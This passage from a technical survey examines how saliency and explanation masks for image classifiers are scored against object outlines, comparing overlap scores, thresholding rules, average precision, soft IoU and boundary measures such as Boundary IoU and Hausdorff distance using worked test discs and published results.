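Accuracy has the opposite bias. On COCO, the empty mask scores 70.39, higher than every method with either classifier. On VOC, it beats RISE, Extremal Perturbations and RTIS with either classifier. The Explainer has the highest accuracy of the six methods in three of the four comparisons. This fits its makers' claim of better masks, but compact masks would score well even with imprecise edges. Grad-CAM's maps, which the Explainer's makers call blurred, reach 70.53 on VOC with VGG-16, further evidence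 that high accuracy doesn't require a sharp outline.

Stalder and colleagues also report MAE, but on VOC it adds no information beyond accuracy. They compute accuracy for a continuous mask by scoring each object pixel as its mask value m and each background pixel as 1 − m, so accuracy is exactly 100 minus MAE for every method. The Explainer, for example, has an accuracy of 74.60 and an MAE of 25.40.

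On COCO the two add up to slightly less than 100 for all six methods, likely because the reference is not strictly binary. A mask of 0.5 everywhere should differ from any binary reference by exactly 50 percent, but its reported error is 49.36 percent. Some reference pixels must therefore have had values between 0 and 1, probably because resizing the outlines blurred their edges. The effect on the averages is tiny, but it would fall on the pixels that a boundary test depends on.

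These are averages from a 2022 comparison, given without confidence intervals, and the VOC figures come from only 210 images. A two-point difference between RTIS and the Explainer might disappear in a larger sample. The metrics' biases follow from their formulas, so they don't depend on the sample.

### What an overlap score can establish

For binary masks, an IoU of J guarantees that the mask covers at least a share J of the object and that at least a share J of the mask lies on the object. The mask's area must also be between J and 1/J times the object's. At an IoU of 0.83, the mask is in the right place and its area is at most 17 percent too small or about 20 percent too large. IoU is therefore a useful check of rough position and size, and a map that highlights the wrong object would fail it.

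A very high IoU does constrain the edge. If a mask of the test disc scores 0.97, at most about 240 pixels are wrong, fewer than one per pixel of the disc's 314-pixel circumference. Explanation masks seldom score close to that. On VOC, the average reference region has the same area as a disc with a radius of about 73 pixels, and a mask that overshot such a disc by 5 pixels all the way round would lose 12 points of IoU. The methods that Stalder and colleagues compared lose 60 points or more. Most of that loss must come from missing parts, extra regions and faint mask values, so a difference of a few points between two methods doesn't show which has better edges.

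The brain tumour study attributes the remaining mismatch mainly to the coarse resolution of the saliency maps. That is plausible for small tumours, but a mean IoU of 0.259 can't confirm it. A circle drawn around a round tumour at almost twice its radius would get that score, and so would a mask of the right size that is partly in the wrong place.

### Scoring trivial masks alongside

Since a mask that ignores the image can beat real methods, evaluators should always report how such masks score on the same data. The obvious ones to include are a full mask, which exposes the bias of IoU, and an empty mask, which exposes the bias of accuracy. A full mask also gets a perfect score on the "loose hit rate" that Rafati and colleagues report, which counts any overlap with the haemorrhage as a success. They left out accuracy because annotators had marked the haemorrhages but not the background. A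 stronger reason to distrust accuracy for small lesions is that an empty mask would label nearly every pixel correctly.

*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) uses a mask covering the whole picture as a baseline. It takes attention maps from a model that reconstructs pictures from brain activity, and compares them with regions outlined by a segmentation model. The maps for faces, bodies and words scored well above the full mask. For scenes, the reference region covered most of the picture, which inflated the full mask's score and would have made the raw IoU of almost any map look good.

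Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed blob at the centre of the image is a harder baseline to beat. The test disc is an extreme case, because a method that returned a centred disc of radius 50 for every image would score perfectly on it.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) shows that this can happen with real data. It tests heatmaps meant to show where an image has been altered, scoring them by how highly they rank the altered pixels. The best heatmap scored 0.466, a fixed centre map 0.462 and a random map 0.170. Compared with the random map alone, the heatmap would have looked clearly successful. The paper instead uses the best trivial map as the baseline, and treats the heatmap and centre map as tied because their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Object size also affects the comparison. The heatmap scored higher on the 58 images with small alterations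 (0.336 to 0.290), while the centre map scored higher on the 8 with the largest (0.925 to 0.743).

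## Scoring a mask that has continuous values

IoU, Dice and pixel accuracy normally count each pixel as either inside or outside the mask, but most saliency maps have continuous values. An evaluator can binarise the map with one threshold, compute the score at many thresholds, use only the order of the pixel values, or adapt the formula to continuous values. This choice can change mask B's IoU from perfect to below 0.5. Masks A and C are binary, so each one's score should be the same under every procedure, but it sometimes differs because some procedures handle thousands of pixels with the same value badly.

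### One threshold

The simplest rule is to cut at 0.5. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, apply it to Grad-CAM maps for RIVAL10, their collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects and of attributes such as ears, wheels and wings. (Their printed formula for IoU divides the shared area by the sum of the two areas without subtracting the overlap, so a perfect mask would score only 0.5. They report averages above 0.5 elsewhere in the paper, so this is presumably a misprint.)

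Thresholding mask B at t keeps a disc with a radius of 70 − 40t pixels. At t = 0.5 this disc matches the object exactly, so mask B gets perfect overlap scores. Any centred fade that passes 0.5 at the object's edge gives the same disc at that threshold, whether the fade is 4 or 80 pixels wide.

In a rescaled saliency map, 0.5 means half of the largest value in that image, so one extreme pixel can change which pixels pass a cut at 0.5. If a single pixel in mask B were twice as bright as the next brightest, rescaling would halve all the other values. The cut would then keep only the core of radius 30, and the IoU would drop from 1.00 to 0.36.

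Another rule cuts each map at its own mean, which makes the result depend on how much empty background the picture contains. Mask B's mean over the whole 224 by 224 image is 0.165. Cutting there gives a disc of radius 63 and an IoU of 0.62, below mask C's. Cropping the image to 140 by 140 pixels, just large enough to hold the mask, would raise the mean to 0.42 and the IoU to 0.89.

Evaluators can also fix the number of pixels to keep, either as a percentage of the image or to match the area of the reference. This suits a map in which nearly every pixel has a different value. A binary mask has only two values, so the cutoff often falls within a large group of tied pixels. The table gives the IoU for each rule, with a range where the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

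| Pixels kept | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of at least 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Value above the image's mean | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 percent of the image | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| As many as the reference has | 0.65 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Mask C has 5,281 pixels with the value 1, but keeping the highest-valued 20 percent of pixels means keeping 10,035. The program must fill the remaining places with pixels that the mask marked as irrelevant, which are all tied. The IoU is 0.42 if it takes them from the top of the image, where they are all background, and 0.78 if they happen to include the whole missing ring. Kim and colleagues' procedure avoids such ties by blurring each map before keeping the top pixels, but this also erases the edge.

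Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, chose their thresholds by hand. To compare their method with Grad-CAM and RISE, they thresholded the rescaled Grad-CAM and RISE maps at 0.2 on one dataset and 0.5 on another. For mask B, these thresholds give IoUs of 0.65 and 1.00. A hand-picked threshold is fair only if the evaluator picks it on separate images and takes equal care with every method.

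### Many thresholds

Computing the score at several thresholds makes the blur visible. The table shows each test mask's IoU at some of the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, along with its best and mean IoU across all nine.

| | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mask B | 0.57 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
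| Mask C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Mask B ranks first by best IoU but below mask A by mean IoU. Reporting only the best IoU therefore favours blurred masks with well-placed edges, while reporting only the mean favours sharp masks that are slightly too large.

The gap between the best and the mean is more informative than either number. It is zero for masks A and C and 0.29 for mask B. Narrowing B's fade to 20 pixels would reduce the gap to 0.16, and a fade of 10 pixels would reduce it to 0.08. The gap also depends on the size of the object, so it isn't a measurement of the fade's width. A 40-pixel fade around a disc with twice the radius also gives 0.16.

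A gap can also appear without any blur. Suppose a mask follows the test disc exactly, with the value 1 in the left half and 0.4 in the right half. Its outline is sharp, but every threshold above 0.4 removes half of the object. The best IoU is 1.00 and the mean is 0.72, almost the same as for mask B. Real masks often have uneven interiors, because some parts of an object matter more to the classifier than others. A large gap is therefore a reason to check the mask's edge, but not proof that the edge is blurred. A gap of zero is more informative, because it means that the IoU is the same at every threshold in the range.

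*FAME* reports IoU at three thresholds, measured against ImageNet's bounding boxes. These are its results in percent for its own method, ordinary Grad-CAM, FullGradCAM and an element-wise variant of Grad-CAM:

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGradCAM | 48.81 | 33.05 | 13.14 |
| FAME | 46.09 | 29.09 | 10.79 |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | 40.15 | 24.40 | 10.70 |
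| Grad-CAM | 38.76 | 23.38 | 10.24 |

The methods rank in the same order at each threshold, but the gaps between them change. FAME leads element-wise Grad-CAM by almost 6 points at 0.3 and by less than 0.1 points at 0.7. Comparisons between papers would go wrong far more easily than comparisons within this table, because papers may use different thresholds. For example, Grad-CAM scores higher at 0.3 than FullGradCAM does at 0.5.

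All four methods lose about three quarters of their IoU between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, whereas a binary mask would lose none. Mask B also loses almost none, because its region is too large at 0.3 and too small at 0.7. The steady fall in the *FAME* results suggests that the regions are already too small for the boxes at 0.3 and that each higher threshold trims more of the object away. For FAME itself, part of the gradual decline in map values is deliberate, because the method smooths its maps with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 7.7 pixels. That blur would spread even a perfect step over about 20 pixels, measured between the values 0.1 and 0.9.

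### Average precision and the order of the pixels

Average precision avoids the choice of threshold by using all of them. It treats the map as a ranking of pixels from most to least salient and asks how well the ranking separates object from background. (Cheng and colleagues' score of the same name applies to whole masks, not to pixels.) At each distinct value in the map, the evaluator keeps every pixel with at least that value and computes the precision P, the share of kept pixels that lie on the object, and the recall R, the share of the object's pixels that are among them. Moayeri and colleagues give the formula

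average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where n runs through the thresholds from the highest value to the lowest.

In mask A, the pixels with the value 1 cover the whole object with a precision of 0.83, so the average precision is 0.83. In mask C, they cover 67 percent of the object with a precision of 1. The missing ring is included only when the threshold reaches 0, which selects the whole image and gives a precision of 0.16. The average precision is therefore 0.67 · 1 + 0.33 · 0.16, or 0.72. Mask B has an average precision of 1.00, because its values fall steadily from the centre and every object pixel ranks above every background pixel.

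Average precision is therefore a rank-based score, one that depends only on the order of the values. Any sharpening that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. One could pass every value m of mask B through an S-shaped curve,

m′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(m − 0.5)))

which pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. The band in which the mask falls from 0.9 to 0.1 shrinks from 32 pixels to 4.4. To the eye, the blurred mask is now crisp, but its average precision is 1.00 before and after.

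The position of the 0.5 line doesn't affect average precision either. Mask B pushed outward by 20 pixels has poor boundary adherence and sharpness, but its average precision is still 1.00 because all the object pixels have the value 1 and all the background pixels have lower values. The right threshold would recover the disc exactly, which is enough for a perfect score, even though people looking at the mask aren't shown that threshold.

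This puts sharp masks at a disadvantage. Average precision combines the outlines that a graded map gives at different thresholds, whereas a binary mask has only one outline, and every wrong pixel lowers its score. Cutting mask B at 0.4, for example, would give a sharp disc of radius 54 and lower its average precision to 0.86. A method that produces nearly binary masks, such as that of Stalder and colleagues, could score lower than one that produces blurred masks for this reason alone.

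The score also depends on how ties are handled. The 0.72 for mask C comes from treating all pixels of equal value as a group, as the formula requires. A program that sorts the pixels and processes tied ones one at a time in random order would give about 0.77. Papers that compare binary masks with continuous maps should state which procedure they used.

Unlike a change in contrast, blur mixes the values of neighbouring pixels and can change how pixels rank by value. For example, it may raise background pixels between an animal's legs above pixels at the tip of its tail, which lowers average precision. The drop reflects this confusion between object and background, not the width of the fade.

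### Soft IoU

IoU can also work on the continuous values directly. Stalder and colleagues replace the shared area with the sum of the smaller of the two values at each pixel, and the total area with the sum of the larger:

soft IoU = Σ min(m, g) / Σ max(m, g)

Here m is the mask's value and g is the reference's, and each sum runs over all pixels. With a binary reference, the numerator is the total mask value inside the object, and the denominator is the object's area plus the total mask value outside it.

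For mask B, the core of radius 30 contributes its full area, 2,827. In the ring from 30 to 50 the value at radius r is (70 − r)/40, and integrating this over the ring gives 3,665. The ring from 50 to 70, which lies outside the object, contributes 1,780 in the same way. The object's area is 7,854, so

soft IoU of B = (2,827 + 3,665) / (7,854 + 1,780) = 6,492 / 9,634 = 0.674

Mask C is zero outside the object, so its soft IoU is its area divided by the object's, 5,281 / 7,854 = 0.672. A mask with a perfectly placed but very blurred edge thus scores the same as one that is perfectly sharp but has a radius 9 pixels too small. A third mask, which follows the disc exactly but has the value 0.67 throughout, would also score 0.67. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the fault is blur, misplacement or faintness.

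Soft IoU is a weighted average of the ordinary IoUs at every threshold from 0 to 1, in which thresholds that produce a larger combined area count for more. This is because the sum of minima equals the shared area averaged over those thresholds, and the sum of maxima equals the combined area averaged in the same way. Reporting soft IoU alone hides how IoU changes with the threshold, which would have distinguished mask B from mask C.

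The score also depends on contrast. In Stalder and colleagues' table, a mask of 0.5 everywhere scores 23.42 on VOC, while the full mask, which has the same shape, scores 33.71. The S-shaped curve likewise raises mask B's soft IoU from 0.67 to about 0.95 without using the image, the classifier or the reference.

Stalder and colleagues computed both IoU and accuracy without a threshold, so the blur in a Grad-CAM map did affect its score in their table, despite their warning that metrics may miss the sharpness of their masks. The table doesn't show how much of the difference between Grad-CAM's 28.78 and their own 38.04 on VOC with VGG-16 comes from blur. They could have estimated this by binarising the masks and scoring them again. A cut at 0.5 raises the IoU of mask B from 0.67 to 1.00, which means that blur caused all of its error, while the same cut leaves the IoU of mask C unchanged.

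The choice of score can reverse a ranking, even among scores that use the continuous values. In *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024), Huang and Liu compare Grad-CAM with their own gradient method and seven others on 3,976 outlined ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM has the best result on a loss derived from Dice and the worst on mean absolute error. This is probably because most of the other methods produce sparse maps of scattered gradients, which are close to an empty mask, and Dice penalizes an empty mask more heavily than mean absolute error does.

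### Scores made for saliency maps

Researchers have also designed scores specifically for saliency maps. The oldest in common use is the pointing game. *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) describes it as the share of attempts in which the map's single highest pixel lies on the object. It needs no threshold and can use a bounding box as the reference, but it ignores every other pixel. Maps that cover very different amounts of the image can therefore score almost the same. On VOC with VGG-16, Nam and Lee report 0.866 for Grad-CAM, with positive values in 70 percent of the image, and 0.878 for their own method, with positive values in 12.5 percent.

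The game does not work for binary masks because they have no single highest pixel. In mask A, 9,503 pixels share the maximum. A program that returns the first of them in reading order would choose one at the top of the disc, 5 pixels outside the object, and count a miss. Byra and Skibbe object to the game for this reason and because it can give zero to a mask that marks the object's border or a region slightly outside it. They propose a hit rate instead, the share of masks with more than half of the mask inside the reference. This test is much easier to pass, since a sharp disc centred on the test object would count as a hit at any radius up to 70 pixels, and so would a dot of a few pixels anywhere on the object.

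Other scores add up the saliency in each region. Moayeri and colleagues use the term saliency precision for the share of saliency inside the object, which Kim and colleagues also report. They pair it with saliency recall, which can detect the parts of the object that a small mask misses. To compute recall, they keep the most salient pixels that together make up 75 percent of the total saliency, then measure the share of the object that those pixels cover. The cut-off adapts to each map, so a faint map isn't at a disadvantage.

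In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) squares the values before computing the share inside the object. Shu applies this to images reconstructed from a classifier's internal channels, but the formula also works for masks. Squaring turns 0.5 into 0.25 and leaves 1 unchanged, so faint values outside the object count for less. This moves mask B from behind mask A to ahead of it.

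The outside–inside ratio divides the average saliency outside the object by the average inside it, so lower is better. Using averages corrects for the background usually being much larger than the object. Moayeri and colleagues compare the same two averages, in a score they describe as a difference but print as a ratio. They found it the most useful of their measures for a different purpose, sorting photographs to find those where the classifier relies on the background. Examples included ships recognised by the water and birds recognised by branches and feeders.

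Nam and Lee use the ratio to judge whether a map is concentrated on the object. Because the maps they compare include negative values, they first rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling affects the outcome because in a map that runs from −1 to 1, a neutral background of 0 becomes 0.5, and the ratio then can't fall below 0.5 however well the map fits. Their own method deliberately gives irrelevant regions negative values, so its background is closer to 0 after rescaling.

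They report the ratio alongside mean average precision on ImageNet-Segmentation, one of the collections that Barkan and colleagues use. With a ResNet classifier, the two measures favor different methods. A method called attribution-guided factorization has the best average precision, 0.622 compared with 0.559 for theirs, but their method has a clearly better ratio, 0.490 compared with 0.767. Relevance-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, has a lower average precision than either but a better ratio than attribution-guided factorization.

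The test masks show similar disagreements:

| Score | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit or miss, depending on ties | hit | hit |
| More than half of the mask on the object (B cut at 0.5) | yes | yes | yes |
| Share of saliency inside | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Share of squared saliency inside | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Saliency recall | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Outside–inside ratio (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |

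Mask C has the worst-placed edge but scores best on three of the last four rows, matching a perfect mask. Only saliency recall penalizes the missing ring, and mask A still gets a perfect score on it despite having a surplus rim.

None of these scores measures where the edge is. If we shuffle the pixel values of mask B at random within the object, and separately within the background, the smooth fade becomes two regions of speckle with no continuous contour. Yet every score in the table stays the same, apart from chance differences in how a program breaks ties, and so do soft IoU, average precision and the IoU at every threshold. All of them depend on which values occur inside the object and which occur outside, but not on where within each region they occur.

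RCAP, short for ReCover and Predict, is different because it shows the pixels to the classifier in their places. Huang and Liu designed it to repair a shortcoming of insertion and deletion, tests that add or remove pixels in order of saliency and, like average precision, use only their rank. RCAP starts from a blank image and restores the most salient 10 percent of pixels, then 20 percent, and so on up to 50. At each step, it multiplies the classifier's confidence in the class by the share of the map's total saliency that the restored pixels hold. The score is the average of these products:

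RCAP = (1/j) · Σ (saliency of restored pixels / total saliency) · (classifier's confidence)

where j is the number of steps, here five. It doesn't require an outline. The share of saliency is meant to capture visual noise, since a map that spreads much of its saliency over low-ranking pixels gets less credit at the early steps.

If the classifier were fully confident at every step, masks A and C would score 1.00 and mask B 0.89, so RCAP penalizes the fade. But it would penalize faint saliency in a distant corner of the image in the same way, and a sharp mask gets full credit for its saliency wherever its edge lies. A misplaced edge lowers the score only if it lowers the classifier's confidence, which may not depend on the object's rim.

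Tied pixel values are a problem here too. Huang and Liu restore every pixel whose value is at or above a given percentile. Masks A and C each cover between 10 and 20 percent of the image, so from the second step onwards the value at that percentile is 0 and the rule restores the entire image. The classifier would receive the complete photograph in four of the five steps, regardless of which pixels the mask had marked.

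In Huang and Liu's experiments, a filter that suppresses less important pixels raised RCAP on ImageNet photographs from 0.309 to 0.438, while the insertion score barely changed, from 0.684 to 0.682. They take this as evidence that insertion overlooks noise. That is plausible, but their filter can change the order of the pixels as well as their values. The Dice-based loss, which compares the map with human outlines, rose from 0.246 to 0.268 over the same range, so the strongest filter had the best RCAP score but matched the outlines worst.

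## Measuring whether the mask follows the object's boundary

A score for boundary adherence has to depend on how far each wrong pixel lies from the object's edge, and overlap scores don't use that distance. Segmentation researchers account for it either by counting only the pixels in a narrow band along the edge or by measuring the distance between the contours of the predicted and reference masks, where a contour is the line of mask pixels that touch the background.

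Both approaches need a binary mask. Mask B cut at 0.5 is identical to the object, so it gets a perfect result on every measure in this section despite its 40-pixel fade. The values below are calculated for ideal circles, so a program that counts pixels will give slightly different results.

### Bands and tolerances

Trimap IoU is ordinary IoU restricted to a band around the reference contour. With G for the reference mask, M for the explanation mask and "band" for all pixels within a distance d of G's contour on either side,

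Trimap IoU = |band ∩ G ∩ M| / |band ∩ (G ∪ M)|

With d = 6 pixels, which is 2 percent of the diagonal of the 224-pixel test image, the band runs from radius 44 to radius 56. Mask A, 5 pixels too large, scores 0.52, but a disc 5 pixels too small scores only 0.16. Cheng and colleagues found the same bias on real object shapes: the score levelled off above zero as they enlarged masks and fell to zero as they shrank them. The bias arises because an oversized mask always contains the part of the band inside the object. A mask that covers the whole test image still scores 0.47, while mask C, which falls 9 pixels short, scores 0. Trimap IoU also ignores errors beyond the band, so a stray patch in the corner does not lower the score.

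The boundary F-measure comes from research on edge detection and compares only the contours. Its precision p is the share of the mask's contour that lies within d of the reference contour, and its recall r is the share of the reference contour that lies within d of the mask's. The score is their harmonic mean, 2pr / (p + r). (The original version pairs each contour pixel with at most one pixel on the other contour. This takes long on large masks, so evaluators usually allow duplicates.)

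Mask A's whole contour is 5 pixels from the object's, so its F-measure is perfect with a tolerance of 6 pixels and 0 with a tolerance of 4. In real masks the distance between the contours varies, which makes the change more gradual, but Cheng and colleagues still saw the average score drop from 1 to 0 within a short range of error sizes. On small objects, even large errors can fall within the tolerance. For example, a mask of radius 10 around a disc of radius 5 has four times the object's area but still gets a perfect score with a tolerance of 6 pixels.

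Averaging the F-measure over several tolerances makes it less abrupt. Cheng and colleagues tried six tolerances, from 0.1 to 2.1 percent of the diagonal. Mask A passes at the two largest, so its average is 0.33. The team found that the averaged version was still too lenient on small objects and much slower to compute.

### Boundary IoU step by step

Their own measure, Boundary IoU, takes a band from each mask. G_d is the set of pixels in the reference mask that lie within d of its contour, M_d is the same set for the explanation mask, and

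Boundary IoU = |G_d ∩ M_d| / |G_d ∪ M_d|

Both bands lie inside their own masks. For mask A and d = 6, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The object's contour has radius 50, so its band is the ring from radius 44 to 50.
2. Mask A's contour has radius 55, so its band is the ring from 49 to 55.
3. The rings share only the strip from 49 to 50, with an area of π(50² − 49²), or 311 pixels.
4. Together they cover everything from 44 to 55, which is π(55² − 44²), or 3,421 pixels.
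5. Boundary IoU is 311 / 3,421, or 0.09.

Mask A's Mask IoU is 0.83. Mask C's band runs from 35 to 41 and doesn't touch the object's band, so C scores 0. A disc only 2 pixels too large scores 0.50, although its Mask IoU is 0.92.

For centred discs with an edge error of e pixels, the squares factor and the radius cancels out:

Boundary IoU = (d − e) / (d + e)

The formula holds as long as e is no larger than d and the bands fit inside the discs. For an error of a given number of pixels, the score is the same whether the mask is too large or too small and whether the disc is small or large, whereas mask IoU changes with both.

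The table compares the measures so far. The extra column is the disc that is 2 pixels too large.

| Measure | 2 pixels too large | Mask A | Mask B, cut at 0.5 | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask IoU | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Trimap IoU, d = 6 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F-measure, d = 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F-measure, d = 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F-measure, mean of six tolerances | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
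| Boundary IoU, d = 6 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 |

### Evidence from simulated and real masks

Cheng and colleagues tested the measures by damaging human-drawn masks from LVIS. They enlarged and shrank the masks, shifted them, cut holes in them, added random noise to the corners of the polygons, and removed corners. For each kind of damage, they varied the severity and the size of the object.

For objects with an area above 96 by 96 pixels, Boundary IoU scores for different severities of mask damage covered more of the range from 0 to 1 than Mask IoU scores did. As object size increased with the damage held constant, Mask IoU rose steadily while Boundary IoU stayed nearly flat. The two measures behaved alike on small objects. The researchers acknowledge that simulated damage may not resemble the errors of real models, and they used several kinds of damage to reduce that risk.

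The effect also appears in real outlines, such as those two people drew of the fridge and the wing. The Boundary IoUs between their annotations were 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing, much closer together than the Mask IoUs of 0.97 and 0.81.

The clearest result comes from the human-drawn COCO masks that they shrank to a coarse grid and enlarged again. They scored these with average precision, first in its usual form (Mask AP) and then with a boundary version (Boundary AP) that judges each mask by the lower of its Mask IoU and its Boundary IoU. For large objects the results were:

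| Grid over the object | Mask AP | Boundary AP |
|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 | 95.0 | 73.0 |
| 56 by 56 | 99.3 | 89.5 |
| 112 by 112 | 99.9 | 97.9 |

For small objects, both scores were 98.9 on the coarsest grid, because 28 cells are enough to draw a small object. The masks were binarised after being enlarged, so the drop to 73.0 reflects lost detail in the outline rather than blur. The position and rough shape of these masks were correct, which is seldom true of explanation masks.

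They then scored real segmentation networks, giving each the true bounding boxes so that only mask quality could differ. Mask R-CNN's Mask AP was higher on large objects (66.0) than on small ones (44.9), but its Boundary AP was far lower on large objects (25.9) than on small ones (44.8), which fits its reputation for blobby outlines. PointRend, designed to produce finer edges, scored 4.7 points higher than Mask R-CNN in Mask AP and 6.0 points higher in Boundary AP, with a gain of 8.5 points in Boundary AP on large objects.

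A third network, BMask R-CNN, beat PointRend by 0.2 points on both overall scores but trailed it by half a point of Boundary AP on large objects. Cheng and colleagues note that this agrees with how the masks look. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and they judged the masks' appearance after designing the measure themselves. The experiment with coarse grids is stronger evidence, because we know in advance which edge is better.

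### Choosing the width of the band

The distance d sets how strict the measure is. If d is large enough to include every pixel of both masks, Boundary IoU equals Mask IoU. If d is very small, even masks drawn by two careful annotators score low against each other.

Cheng and colleagues used that disagreement to choose d. Two experts independently outlined the same objects in images from COCO and ADE20K, another segmentation dataset. With d set to 2 percent of the image diagonal, which averaged 15 pixels, the median Boundary IoU between the experts was above 0.9. By the formula for discs, a Boundary IoU of 0.9 at d = 15 corresponds to a uniform gap of about 0.8 pixels. Typical disagreement is therefore much smaller than the 1 percent of the diagonal that annotators seldom exceed. For Cityscapes, a collection of larger street photographs with excellent outlines, they kept the same distance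 in pixels, which is 0.5 percent of the diagonal.

The Boundary IoU paper gives two rules for choosing d, the width of the boundary band, on other datasets. How closely annotators agree sets the lowest sensible d. Above that minimum, d should suit current methods and shrink as they improve. Reinke and colleagues warn that d must be chosen carefully and that Boundary IoU does not compensate for differences between annotators.

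The second rule matters most for explanation masks, because a value of d that suits segmentation networks can be too strict for them. At d = 6, every centred disc that misses the edge by 6 pixels or more scores 0, including the disc in the table that is 20 pixels too large, so the measure doesn't distinguish moderate errors from large ones.

| Band | Mask A, 5 pixels off | Mask C, 9 pixels off | 20 pixels too large |
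|---|---|---|---|
| d = 6 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| d = 25 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Mask IoU | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

For maps enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid, whose cells are 32 pixels wide, d = 6 would give mostly zeros. An evaluator comparing these maps with finer ones could report scores at two or three values of d. Choosing these values before seeing the scores is important because the choice determines which differences are visible.

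### The disc and the ring

Boundary IoU can give a perfect score to a mask that misses most of the object. Suppose a mask marks only the outermost 6 pixels of the test disc, the ring from radius 44 to 50. With d = 6, this ring is the object's band. It is also the mask's band, because every pixel in the ring is within 6 pixels of the ring's contour. The bands are identical, so Boundary IoU is 1.00, though the mask covers less than a quarter of the object.

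Cheng and colleagues describe this case and propose taking the minimum of Mask IoU and Boundary IoU, which gives the ring a score of 0.23, its Mask IoU. In their experiments, Boundary IoU exceeded Mask IoU in only about 0.1 percent of cases, and in all of them the mask had an accurate outline but was missing its interior.

That figure comes from segmentation, where networks rarely leave out the middle of an object. Attribution methods might do so more often, since a gradient map can respond mainly to edges. The minimum should therefore be the default for explanation masks. It is better to report both scores as well, because a minimum of 0.23 could come from either a hollow mask with an exact outline or a filled mask with a poor one.

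### Distances between contours

Contour distances do not need a band. For each pixel on one contour, a program finds the nearest pixel on the other and records the distance, then repeats this in the opposite direction. The common measures summarise these distances differently:

- The Hausdorff distance (HD) is the largest distance in either direction.
- HD95 replaces the largest distance with the 95th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels don't determine the result.
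- The average surface distance (ASD) is the mean distance from the mask's contour to the reference contour.
- The average symmetric surface distance (ASSD) pools the distances from both directions and takes their mean.
- The mean average surface distance (MASD) computes a mean for each direction and averages the two.

Reinke and colleagues report that HD and HD95 are the most commonly used boundary measures. On the test masks, all five measures give 5 pixels for mask A, 0 for mask B cut at 0.5, and 9 for mask C. They match the definition of boundary adherence and are easy to interpret because they are in pixels. They also keep increasing when the error is large, so the disc that is 20 pixels too large gets a distance of 20.

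The agreement ends when a mask has errors away from the edge. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, produced such errors one at a time in 300 artificial reference masks of 160 by 160 pixels. These are the average results, with distances in pixels:

| Error | Mask IoU | ASD | ASSD | HD | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stray pixel | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 64.5 | 0 |
| A stray patch of 5 by 5 | 0.99 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 67.3 | 63.7 |
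| A missing part of 8 by 8 | 0.97 | 0 | 5.0 | 70.1 | 66.4 |
| Half of the object missing, from the interior | 0.50 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

A single stray pixel raises HD to 64 pixels. HD95 avoids that problem, but a stray patch of 25 pixels causes it again. A hole that removes half of the object raises HD95 much less than the patch does, because the hole's edge is never far from the outer contour. ASD is 0 when part of the object is missing and the mask's remaining contour lies exactly on the reference contour. ASSD and MASD avoid this failure because they also measure from the reference contour to the mask's contour.

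The names of these metrics are no more reliable than "pixel accuracy" was. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) compares open-source programs and finds that they define the percentile and the averages differently. MONAI and MedPy define HD95 in different ways, and Anima reports the larger of the two one-way averages where others report their mean. Pang and Zhao observe that their 5 by 5 patch affects the 95th percentile when it is calculated over the mask's own contour pixels, but not when it is calculated over the pixels of both contours together. One program could therefore report an HD95 of 64 pixels and another close to 0 for the same pair of masks.

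The averages differ in a similar way for the mask that is exact except for a stray square in one corner. This mask matches mask A on every overlap score, but its average distance is 25 pixels from the mask to the object, 15 if both directions are pooled, and 13 if the two one-way averages are weighted equally. For mask A, all three averages are 5 pixels. Boundary IoU reverses this ranking. It is higher for the mask with the stray square (0.68) than for mask A (0.09), because the square adds to the union but leaves the object's own band fully matched.

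Boundary IoU seems to rank the masks correctly here by how well they follow the object, because the first mask's edge is perfect wherever there is an object. The distance average depends on both the quality of the edge and how far away the stray region is, and in this example the stray region's distance has the larger effect.

### Measures from research on superpixels

"Boundary adherence" is a common phrase in research on superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. An algorithm divides the whole image into hundreds or thousands of these patches, and a good division has patch borders wherever an object ends.

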